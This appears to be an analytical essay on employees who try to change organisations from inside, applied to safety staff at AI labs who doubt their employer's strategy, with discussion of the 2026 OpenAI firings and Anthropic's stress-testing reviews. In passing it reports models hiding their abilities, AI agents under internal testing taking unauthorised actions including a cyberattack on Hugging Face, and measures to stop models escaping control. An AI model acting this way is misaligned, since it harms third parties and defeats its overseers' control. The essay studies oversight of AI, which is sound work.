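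CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing on women who work this way, gives two examples. Elsa Jackson, a marketing executive at a cosmetics company, thought its advertisements were alienating Caribbean women by showing them as housekeepers and nannies. She tried out her objection on trusted colleagues in another department before taking it to the advertising group. The company quickly withdrew several campaigns, and the group recruited a woman of colour. Jennifer Donaldson was the only woman at her level in a medical equipment company where people shouted at each other in meetings. When the men interrupted her, she told them she was not going to waste her time if they wouldn't listen to each other. The president promised to run better meetings, and many of the men admitted they had hated the shouting too.

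Both women succeeded quickly, partly because neither questioned the company's purpose. Jackson's objection could help the company sell cosmetics to women it had been offending, and Donaldson complained about wasted time, which hardly anyone defends. Jackson's trusted colleagues would probably have been less welcoming if she had argued that the company should stop persuading women they needed cosmetics.

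Tempered radicals stay in their jobs while holding on to a commitment from outside. Other insiders leave central jobs because they want to change the organisation. Huising (2019), in *Moving off the Map*, studied employees on teams that made detailed maps of how their organisations operated. They had thought of the organisation as stable and designed, but while mapping it they came to see it as something people continually produced through their dealings with each other. They also concluded that their central jobs achieved less than they had imagined and helped keep the organisation inefficient. They felt alienated from those jobs and chose to move to less central ones devoted to change, where they felt able to improve the whole organisation.

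These people moved to the edge of the organisation because they already wanted change. But their old jobs stayed the same after they left. Suppose a purchasing manager finds that her department mostly delays other people's orders, so she joins the redesign team. Her successor, who hasn't seen the map, will take over a department that still delays orders.

People can also feel able to change an organisation without changing it. Huising's 2008 thesis, *The pursuit of organizational change*, analysed the experiences of 57 employees on seven redesign teams. The employees became committed to working for change across organisations, though they had not necessarily succeeded in changing their own.

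In *Duality and Social Position*, Nigam, Sackett and Golden (2022) studied people who were outsiders to an organisation but insiders to its profession. The government of Ontario sent teams of coaches to hospitals that wanted to run surgery more efficiently. Each team had a doctor and three managers or administrators who did similar jobs at other hospitals. The coaches had no authority to order changes. One researcher observed seven visits over six months, for 35 to 40 hours each.

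On each three-day visit, the coaches began by interviewing staff about what was going wrong. Staff then chose the most important problems, and the coaches helped them agree on solutions and a timetable. At all seven hospitals, staff agreed on a plan for at least one problem they had previously been unable to solve. Nigam and colleagues think this worked because both groups came to expect the coaches to act both as outsiders, who could question local habits, and as peers, who knew the work.

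The researchers acknowledge that a plan isn't a completed change. These plans were also for running surgery more efficiently, which is content innovation. The coaches had an advantage few employees have. The hospitals had asked for them, and the coaches went home after three days, so they could ask awkward questions without having to keep working with a surgeon they had offended.

### Should a newcomer conform first?

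CGO Insights describes a woman who wanted her employer to provide on-site child care. She risked not being promoted if she campaigned straight away, and putting off her concerns for too long if she waited until she was senior.

Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, gives a reason to wait. He wanted to explain why groups seem to choose leaders who uphold their norms and then let those leaders change the norms. He proposed that people build up "idiosyncrasy credit", a store of good impressions that determines how far they can depart from a group's expectations before it punishes them. Being good at the group's main work adds to the credit, and so can status outside the group. Recent odd behaviour reduces it, though Hollander thought the same behaviour reduces it less for someone who has a lot. When the credit runs out, the group no longer regards the person as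 a member.

On this account, a newcomer who objects in her first month uses up credit she hardly has. If she waits, does good work and does what people expect, she builds up enough credit to object later. Someone who arrives with an outstanding reputation, or turns out to be much better at the work than anyone expected, may have enough credit to object quite early, even without a record of conforming.

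Hollander proposed the theory without testing it, but Lupu and colleagues' interviews partly support it. Senior people could cut their hours without much fear of consequences, while junior staff needed a supervisor's permission. One woman at the law firm began working four days a week, without a formal agreement, after she became a partner. An audit director planned to do the same as soon as she made partner, though she resented having to wait.

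These cases also suggest that credit lets one person depart from the norm without changing what people expect of the next person. Juniors who see a partner take Fridays off may conclude only that partners can do as they like.

Nicholson's idea of absorption, in which the person changes to fit the job, gives a reason not to wait, because by the time a newcomer has earned the right to object, she may no longer want to. CGO Insights warns that women who learn to be insiders may become less likely to use their position to press for wider change. Lupu and colleagues interviewed a law partner near the end of his career whose biggest regret was having regarded working every weekend as inevitable. He presumably had enough standing to stop years earlier, but hadn't realized he could.

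Other professionals at the two firms did come to question long hours, often after an illness, a death or the birth of a child, but their doubts tended to fade as they returned to their routines. The doubts lasted longer in people who had been through several crises or had felt especially strongly. This suggests that an objection can disappear without anyone answering it. But the evidence comes only from people's recollections, and an objection to long hours may fade for different reasons than a belief that one's employer has the wrong aims.

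People can conform outwardly without changing their minds. Follmer and colleagues describe "chronic pretenders", who adjust their behaviour and stay, but never quite feel that they fit. One manager toned down his humour at his boss's request, but apparently liked joking as much as before. Yet pretending can be a strain. The director of a non-profit copied her predecessor's gushing emails to please the board and disliked doing it. CGO Insights says that people who feel torn like this may end the discomfort by leaving or assimilating. Follmer and colleagues did their second interviews after only two months, which is too soon to know how long people can keep pretending.

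The academics in Lam's study are the best evidence that someone can adapt first and challenge later. Some of the more experienced ones led the campaigns for the new doctorate and the new career path after years of learning academic ways. But others said they were no longer practitioners at all. Unlike a recent graduate, the campaigners also had long earlier careers, which gave them an older idea of good work to hold on to.

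To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to follow newcomers for several years, starting before their first day. They would ask the newcomers privately, at intervals, what the job should be for, and ask colleagues how much they respected each newcomer. They would also record who challenged the job's purpose, when, and with what result, and keep in touch with those who left. Hollander would be right if private views mostly held steady and challenges succeeded more often as people gained standing. Absorption would be the better account if views shifted before people had much standing, especially among those who conformed most. The researchers would also have to ask why people changed their minds, because a good argument will have persuaded some of them.

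Both accounts could be true, in which case the best time to object depends on how quickly each process works. Suppose a newcomer's challenge would have a 10 per cent chance of success in her first year and a 40 per cent chance in her fifth, but the chance that she still wants to make it falls from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Her overall chance of a successful challenge is then 9 per cent if she plans to speak up in the first year (0.9 × 0.1) and 8 per cent if she plans to wait until the fifth (0.2 × 0.4). If she instead had a 50 per cent chance of still wanting to object in the fifth year, waiting would be much better, with a 20 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 0.4).

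These numbers are invented, and none of the studies measured either rate. The calculation also assumes that the decision she objects to will still be open in five years. That would be a safe assumption about opening a nursery, which a company can do in any year, but not about postponing a product launch, which may have happened by then.

### What the successful attempts had in common

Hardly anyone succeeded alone. The media arts academics had a committee, Jackson tested her objection on friendly colleagues, and auditors who worked shorter hours depended on supervisors and teams who tolerated this. One senior manager in audit had a partner ready to step in when another partner tried to add to her full workload. Emily's formal contract for three days a week wasn't enough, because her colleagues never accepted it.

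Successful reformers also tended to ask for changes their organisation could make without abandoning its existing aims. The hospitals already wanted to run surgery more efficiently, and universities could appoint professors of practice and keep all their other professors. This made the changes easier to agree to, but probably also kept them fairly small. None of these studies describes an employee who persuaded an organisation to give up a purpose its leaders still wanted to pursue.

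Changes were most likely to last when they became official, for example as a degree programme or a job title, because these can outlast the person who created them. A private agreement about how someone spends Fridays probably ends when that person leaves.

It also helped if people could fail without losing much. Some of the auditors and lawyers who cut their hours had accepted that they might never get promoted, and one auditor said he was lucky that his wife earned enough for him not to worry. The hospital coaches had jobs elsewhere. A newcomer who needs the salary, the visa or her manager's good opinion has more to lose by raising the same objection.

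However, researchers study failures less often than successes, and several of these studies were likely to miss them. Lam could find only people who had stayed in academia, and Meyerson sought out people who already thought of themselves as change agents. For their second round of interviews, Follmer and colleagues looked for people who had stayed with their employers. Lupu and colleagues did record who left, which is one reason their results are less encouraging. Without more studies of failed attempts, it is hard to know how much allies or an official title help, since many people who failed may have had them too.

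## Which kind of innovation would a safety hire who doubts the lab's strategy need?

The kind of innovation a safety hire (someone an AI developer has newly employed to reduce the risks of its models) would need depends on what she doubts. She may think that her team's tests are poor, or that nobody should build such models at all. Both are doubts about the lab, but a better test would resolve only the first.

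### Four doubts

A lab's strategy is its plan for what to build, how fast, and under which safety conditions. Someone can object to the plan, to the safety work done under it, or to the company being in this business at all.

| What she doubts | How she might put it | What would answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The safety methods are too weak | "Our tests miss models that hide what they can do" | Content innovation |
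| The safety job serves the wrong end | "They want me to clear models for release, and I should be finding out whether they're safe" | Role innovation |
| The company's strategy is wrong | "We shouldn't train the next model until we understand this one" | Organisational change |
| The company should not be doing this at all | "Nobody should build this, and I'm helping" | Leaving |

Organisational change here means a change to the whole company's plan. A safety hire can't make it just by doing her own job differently.

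She may have several of these doubts and not know which matters most to her. She could find out by imagining that the company has given her what she asks for. If she would still dread the next release after getting better tests, her main doubt is about something other than the tests.

The last row covers beliefs that people can hold separately. Despite his doubts, Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic has to stop unilaterally, partly because some of its rivals apparently intend to carry on whatever anyone else does (*Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*). He accepts that an employee usually strengthens whatever her institution is already doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But her particular work can push the other way. Believing that the company shouldn't be doing this commits her to leaving only if she also thinks that her own work makes things worse, or that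 taking part is wrong whatever she achieves.

People also leave to change strategy from outside. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety, so moving to a rival would not have resolved his objection. He chose METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He doubts that the public will become willing to restrain AI companies while it can't see what they are doing.

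### Making it someone's job to test the strategy

A safety hire who changed the purpose of her own role would still leave the strategy to the few leaders who decide it, but she could get them to expect whoever held her job to test that strategy. Carlsmith thinks that every company on course to build superintelligence is betting that it will get lucky and not need rapid advances in safety research, or that less powerful AIs will make those advances, if it isn't betting on something worse. The second bet assumes, among other things, that people will be able to tell when an AI's research is wrong.

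A safety hire could partly test that assumption now. She might take ten pieces of safety research written by a model, plant a serious mistake in each, and see how many her colleagues find. The plan would look somewhat better if they found nine, but if they found only three, the company's leaders ought to know before they rely on such research. The test would be limited because a more capable model might make subtler mistakes than the ones she planted, or make them on purpose.

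At first this would only be an experiment. It would become role innovation once leaders expected anyone in the job to tell them whether the strategy's assumptions were still true. By that standard, a predecessor who measured every model accurately but never examined those assumptions would have done only part of the job.

This is probably the most that someone who doubts the strategy can get by changing her own role. Joe Rogero's *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises engineers never to join a leading AI lab. He says what matters is who can notice that their efforts are failing and will then stop until they understand more, and he thinks every major lab fails this test. Even if a company makes it someone's job to notice failure, the people who run the company decide whether to stop.

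### Five things an evaluator might do

Take an evaluator whom a company has hired to test models before release. Her managers expect accurate results by the date the product team needs them, and she thinks the company is moving too fast. She might try any of these:

| Change | Classification | Whose consent she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Build a test that is better at catching models that hide their abilities | Content innovation | Her own team |
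| Test models during training as well as just before release | Content innovation | The people who train the models and share out computing power |
| Set a test result above which the company won't release a model without extra safeguards | Hard case | Whoever is in charge of the safety policy, perhaps including the board |
| Report regularly on whether the strategy's assumptions hold | Role innovation | Her manager, and the leaders who would get the reports |
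| Obtain a mandate to advise against release | Role innovation | Whoever decides on releases |

The better test is the easiest change to make, as long as it stays within her team. Neel Nanda runs a Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that DeepMind's safety staff have a lot of freedom to choose what they work on, but that it is much harder to get a technique into a model that customers use. The people who decide want to know whether the technique solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse at anything else, what it costs to run, and how much work it takes to build in.

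So the evaluator would need many more people's consent to turn her test into a monitor that checked every user's request. She would have to show that it rarely flagged innocent requests, which Nanda says academic papers often don't check. A monitor that only reads the model's text would meet less resistance than one that changes the calculations inside the model, because other teams share the code for those calculations and may worry that she will break something of theirs.

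Testing during training has the same purpose as testing before release, so it would usually count as content innovation. But it takes computing power and time from people who have deadlines. It may also be the most important item in the table, because advice against release comes too late to prevent harm that models do during internal testing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that models under internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

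The threshold is hard to classify because the answer depends on what the company has already promised. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy name dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards that each level of danger requires. Nanda calls such policies a way to create "managed crises". For example, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early warning level for helping with cyberattacks, people at the company became much more interested in preparing safeguards. If the evaluator's employer has a policy like this, another threshold is a better way to do what it already intends. If it has none, her results would for the first time decide whether the company could release a model, which would give her job a new purpose. That would also change the company's strategy slightly, since safety conditions are part of it.

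The change might not last, though. Carlsmith points out that companies can revise these policies without breaking their own amendment procedures, and he expects this to matter more as competition increases. Whenever the policy's owners were tempted to loosen it, the evaluator would need their consent again.

A mandate to advise against release leaves the decision with the people who already make it, although it sounds like the boldest of the five. They could read her advice and still release the model. But they would expect the advice, so she would no longer have to decide each time whether it is her place to object. Giving her the power to block a release would be organisational change, because the executives who now decide would lose some of their authority.

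### Which mode would she end up in?

By Nicholson's theory, a junior evaluator who is new to the field should end up in absorption, meaning that she will change much more than the job does, because nearly everything about the job is new to her and other people choose most of what she tests. Rogero expects labs to keep their most important information for senior researchers, and to become stricter about this as the stakes rise. If he is right, she will also have less information than the people she disagrees with.

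She may still have some influence through other people. Nanda says that a few senior people at DeepMind deal with the rest of the company on safety, and most of his team help by giving them good research to support their arguments. A junior evaluator's results might therefore help someone else challenge the strategy successfully, even if her own role is the same at the end of the year.

Determination seems more likely for a senior evaluator who has spent years running similar tests elsewhere and has a reputation outside the company. She already knows the work, and her managers will probably let her choose how to do it. Carlsmith also had an outside reputation, but he is a better candidate for exploration. He agreed before he started how freely he could write, which gave him some discretion, but he had written about AI companies only from a distance and expected to learn a great deal.

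The theory is weak evidence about safety hires, because tests of it gave mixed results and none involved AI safety staff. Jobs at AI companies can also change faster than the theory allows for. Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research, but within months the team's leader stepped down and Nanda began to take over.

The theory also does not predict whether a role's purpose will change. To find out, a senior evaluator would do better to ask, before accepting the job, who would read her results and whether such results had ever delayed a release.

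The prediction is most useful to the junior recruit as a warning that her views may be the first thing to change. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) makes the same point about anybody who thinks a company isn't taking the risks seriously enough. It recommends keeping friends outside the company and being ready, financially and psychologically, to quit. Nanda says it takes him effort to think differently from the people around him, and he advises anybody who is no better at it against joining a lab that cares less about safety.

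### Ten people with little influence

Some people argue that a safety hire can do a lot of good without changing the lab's strategy or even her own role. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company in a great hurry where ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that nobody intended. The company talks about the risks of AI but doesn't take misalignment very seriously.

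Shlegeris thinks the ten could gather concrete evidence of danger, which might make their colleagues more willing to act. They could introduce measures that make a model less likely to escape the company's control. They could also do research towards a model that people could more safely trust with decisions. Because they have little political capital, they would have to make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. Their measures would therefore need to use little computing power, perhaps 3 per cent of the company's total, and make hardly any work for other teams.

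Most of this is content innovation by people who object to the strategy. Shlegeris expects the ten to make a reckless company substantially less dangerous, though not to turn it into a careful one. For that reason, he usually advises people not to quit a company with very few safety staff. He excludes Anthropic from this argument because so many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

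Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of DeepMind's safety work, objected in a comment on *Ten people on the inside* that almost anything useful would affect other people's work, since even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting somebody. He also thought that a company that didn't value the work would give it closer to 0.3 per cent of its computing power. He accepted that the ten might check records of how the company's own staff were using its models, especially if the company could also learn something it wanted to know from those checks.

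That exception may be the best answer to his objection. People put up with extra work if they get something out of it. Nanda recommends looking for techniques that colleagues want now, for their own reasons, and that will matter more for safety later. A company might start to monitor a model's written reasoning because the model keeps cheating on its tasks, which annoys customers. Once the monitor is running, it is much easier to ask for a version that also looks for more dangerous behaviour. But a safety hire who works this way will depend on what her colleagues want, and they may never want what she thinks is most important.

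### Do better methods keep a bad strategy going?

Rogero thinks they do. He argues that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling" and leaves the hard problems unsolved. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as safety research and was a breakthrough in making chatbots companies could sell. He warns that even tests for dangerous abilities can become targets for developers who want a better-performing model.

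Wei Dai (2025) makes the argument more precise in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He thought of this version after feeling bad about Carlsmith's move to Anthropic without knowing why. He argues that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow a release while safety problems they can see remain unsolved, but will probably allow one despite problems they can't see or don't understand. Solving a visible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

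For example, suppose a company will release its model as soon as it has solved a visible problem, which would normally take five years. Researchers need four years to solve a hidden problem that nobody in charge knows about, so they would normally finish a year before the release. If a safety hire solves the visible problem in three years, everyone will congratulate her, but the company will release the model a year before the hidden problem is solved.

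The argument depends on leaders delaying a release until obvious faults are fixed. One commenter doubted that they would, and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, became known as "MechaHitler". If companies will release models with obvious faults, then fixing a fault makes the model safer without bringing the release forward. But if visible problems don't delay a release, our evaluator's evidence of danger probably won't either.

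Progress on a hidden problem can also depend on first solving a visible one. According to Wei Dai, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has defended training from human feedback with a similar argument. This is a good reason to do some work on visible problems, but it could be used to justify almost any such work.

Wei Dai thinks that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, but he doesn't conclude that people should stay out of AI companies. When a commenter suggested going to Anthropic to make such problems visible, he said he hoped Carlsmith would. His argument therefore supports the evaluator's reports on the strategy's assumptions, because they could show leaders a problem they didn't know they had, but it counts against her better test if that test only measures a danger her managers already worry about.

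Cheaper methods can also shift a lab's strategy without changing anyone's mind. If a safeguard adds 20 per cent to the cost of running a model, leaders who fear their competitors may refuse it. If a safety hire cuts that to 1 per cent, the same leaders may well require it for every release. She would then have made the company's safety conditions stricter just by improving a method.

She might get the opposite result if the company was already holding a model back because it had no affordable safeguard, since providing one would let the company go ahead sooner. Before she starts, she could usefully ask whether the company is going ahead without the safeguard or waiting for it. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall even when it speeds up AI, but says that experts disagree strongly about which research does.

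Nanda goes further and says that safety work that doesn't improve a model at all is probably bad safety work, because the aim is a model that does what people want. He doesn't think companies would do all of the useful safety work anyway. When a problem suddenly becomes urgent, engineers use the standard fix of training the model on more examples of good behaviour. He thinks this would fail for a problem like deception, so somebody needs to have a better fix ready. Rogero and Nanda agree that safety research makes models more useful, but disagree about whether a more useful model brings disaster closer.

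### Can anyone change the plan from inside?

Rogero says nobody who joins a lab now will be able to slow it down. To do so, a new hire would have to gain influence in an organisation that wants to go faster, avoid coming to agree with it, push it against its own financial interests, and survive the reaction. He thinks people at OpenAI tried this and lost. 80,000 Hours is less pessimistic, but still advises against taking a job mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions.

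Nanda thinks some people can influence decisions by becoming trusted technical advisers, and gives Shah as an example. Such an adviser says when an alarming claim is weak, so that leaders listen when she warns them of a real danger. This role takes a lot of time away from research, and most safety researchers at DeepMind have an impact in other ways.

An adviser of this kind has to seem neutral, which is awkward for someone who already thinks the strategy is wrong. If she says so, leaders may discount her advice as what she would have said anyway, but if she hides her view, she is being dishonest with people whose trust she needs. Carlsmith avoided concealment by publishing his doubts before he started, which was easier for him than it would be for an unknown recruit.

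Labs' strategies may also be less settled than Rogero suggests. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Partly in response to such concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. In September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, two senior colleagues who were staying at the company supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that employees were more worried the more senior they were.

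Rogero wrote about what one new employee could do, not what 1,300 people could do together. An evaluator who signed the letter would have joined an attempt to change the organisation without changing her own role. But the pauses seem to have changed the timetable more than the plan. OpenAI says it began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

The lab's leaders may share the hire's doubt. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown in September 2026. If they meant it, they already think the race is dangerous and are racing because they fear each other, so she doesn't have to persuade them of the danger. Benton says companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law, so governments would have to give them legal protection.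 She would therefore need the consent of government officials as well as people at AI companies.

Carlsmith gives this as a reason to have people inside the companies as well as outside. Companies are well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to support regulation, and both make it easier to restrain everyone at once. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business.

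A safety hire might instead hope to warn the public at a crucial moment. Rogero sympathises, but thinks a junior employee is unlikely to see the crucial evidence, and that anyone can give such a warning only once before the company moves her away from sensitive work. She may also find that what alarms her means little to outsiders. These are good reasons not to take a job only to give a warning. They also support the stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses that Benton wants, which would make the public less dependent on one employee's courage and timing.

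### If the doubter is wrong

A safety hire who doubts the lab's strategy may be wrong. A new employee has usually seen less of the lab's evidence than the people who made the plan, and she may underestimate how much worse a rival would behave if it took the lead. But as 80,000 Hours points out, the colleagues who reassure her work there partly because they believe in the lab's decisions, so their agreement with each other isn't strong evidence that the strategy is right.

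This affects which role innovation she should seek. If she makes it her job to find reasons to wait, and the strategy was right, she will delay useful models and teach her colleagues to ignore the safety team. If she tests the strategy instead, both she and the company gain something whether she is right or wrong. Leaders are also more likely to agree to this, because a chief executive who is confident in the plan has little reason to refuse a fair test.

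She would have to say beforehand which results would change her mind. If her colleagues found nine of the ten planted mistakes and she then said that ten were too few, they would be right to stop trusting her tests.

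## What has happened when AI safety staff challenged the purpose of their work?

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

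Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI said all three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both accounts.

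### Was talking to METR part of the job?

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, but OpenAI could still have forbidden him to share some information without permission. Outsiders can't judge his case because OpenAI hasn't said what he told METR or which rule it broke. The company did tell NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment.

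The two sides also disagree about how settled the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

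If OpenAI is right, Korbak ignored the methods it had laid down, but if he is right, he was still working out with his colleagues what a new role required, and OpenAI decided afterwards that it didn't like the result. People in a new role are especially vulnerable to this kind of dispute because they can't point to a predecessor who did the same thing.

### What were the three trying to change?

By his own account, Korbak's response was custodial, because he accepted the purpose of the investigation and upheld norms that had governed OpenAI's work with outsiders since its early days. OpenAI accuses him of mishandling information, not of giving his job a new purpose, so he isn't a role innovator by its account either.

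Balesni's work comes closer to role innovation. He was seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep their models monitorable, so that people could follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. These commitments would rule out some designs the companies might otherwise use, so he was also trying to change strategy. He says OpenAI told him on his last call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

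Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni coordinated this work with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. But that understanding is weaker than a mandate. Senior people may like the idea of an agreement between companies without expecting a particular researcher to negotiate it, and only they can say what they expected of Balesni.

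Wang says OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the dismissal had nothing to do with the purpose of her job. The company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

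Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Staff at the leading companies used the term in an open letter in July, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. The campaign was an attempt at organisational change. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. But supporting a slowdown was evidently not enough to get someone fired, or OpenAI would have fired hundreds of people.

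| | Work at issue | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | Kind of change attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | None, by his account |
| Balesni | Commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Possibly role innovation, in pursuit of organisational change |
| Wang | Access to an executive's inbox, for recruiting | Accessing the executive's email | None in this work; her ideas on pacing called for organisational change |

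OpenAI might have had good reasons that it can't publish. Employers often stay quiet about individual dismissals, and an AI company has secrets to protect from competitors. But its silence makes it hard for remaining staff to know what they are allowed to do. Wang wrote that the message to them was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be dismissed next. OpenAI showed NPR a memo in which a research leader denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

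One recommendation was to tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four such organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

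That is clearer than what Korbak says he had to work with, but it may also leave employees with less freedom. An evaluator who notices a problem outside her own project can't informally explain it to an assessor. Korbak complained that the programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

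### The departures of 2024

OpenAI had lost safety staff over its priorities before. Its Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (AI that can do most things people can) (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

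Leike complained about the company, not the purpose of his own job, which he seems to have liked. He soon joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. By August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to an October article in Fortune (2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left, told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Kokotajlo is right, the employer was the role innovator because it gave the researchers' job a new purpose, and the researchers who resisted were custodians defending the old one, which was to find out about risks and tell people.

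A later dispute about economic research shows how the company might defend such a change. After the researcher Tom Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). OpenAI denies that it suppressed research and says it has expanded its economic work. A company can reasonably want its researchers to help solve the problems they find, but letting them publish a problem only once the company has an answer to it would change their job.

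Some people who left have kept trying to change OpenAI. Fortune reported that twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them contribute to Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company, and argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Because they had left, they no longer had roles there to change or managers who could stop them.

### A team whose job is to doubt

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger announced Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and said it would look for ways in which the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. A newcomer to this team who criticises her colleagues' work is making a custodial response, because everyone expects criticism from her. The role innovation happened earlier, when someone persuaded the company to create the team.

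*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the stress-testing team a chance to show what it could do. The report assessed whether misalignment in Anthropic's models might contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler reviewed it for the stress-testing team, and METR reviewed it from outside. Anthropic (2025) called this a pilot of a possible future accountability process.

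The stress-testing team had all the information the report's authors had. Sam Bowman explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team checked their facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote what was basically a critique. Both sets of reviewers accepted the conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The authors didn't accept every criticism, and they published the report and the reviews without waiting for everyone to agree.

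Bowman and colleagues say that writing the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers. The work also contributed to training changes meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. These were content innovations, but they affected how the whole company trained its models. An evaluator without such a mandate might have had the same ideas without anyone being obliged to read them.

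Employees outside the stress-testing team can sometimes see the same evidence. When Anthropic removed sensitive passages from the public version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it let both the team and its wider technical staff read them. So a doubter elsewhere in the company might be able to check the argument herself. The team's advantage is that people expect a written answer from it.

### Does the mandate reach the strategy?

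The reviewers mainly had to decide whether the authors had judged the risk from existing models correctly. Someone could agree that they had and still think Anthropic should not train the next model. Of the four doubts about a lab, this kind of review deals most directly with weak safety methods. It can also address the strategy when the reasons for a conclusion affect what the company does next.

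METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report contains such a reason. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

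Someone who doubts the strategy could also use this criticism of the safety case. If the models are safe mostly because they can't do much harm, making them more capable removes that protection. An evaluator could reasonably ask her managers what will replace it before the next model is ready. The review gives her a good argument, but it doesn't get her into the meeting where leaders decide.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. In response to its comments, they made minor changes to wording, clarity and methodology but didn't change any conclusions. Their severe tone suggests that they did not fear the veto. But a reviewer who expects to need the company's permission next year may still choose her words carefully without anyone outside knowing.

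In November METR reported on a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research, with much more access to private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

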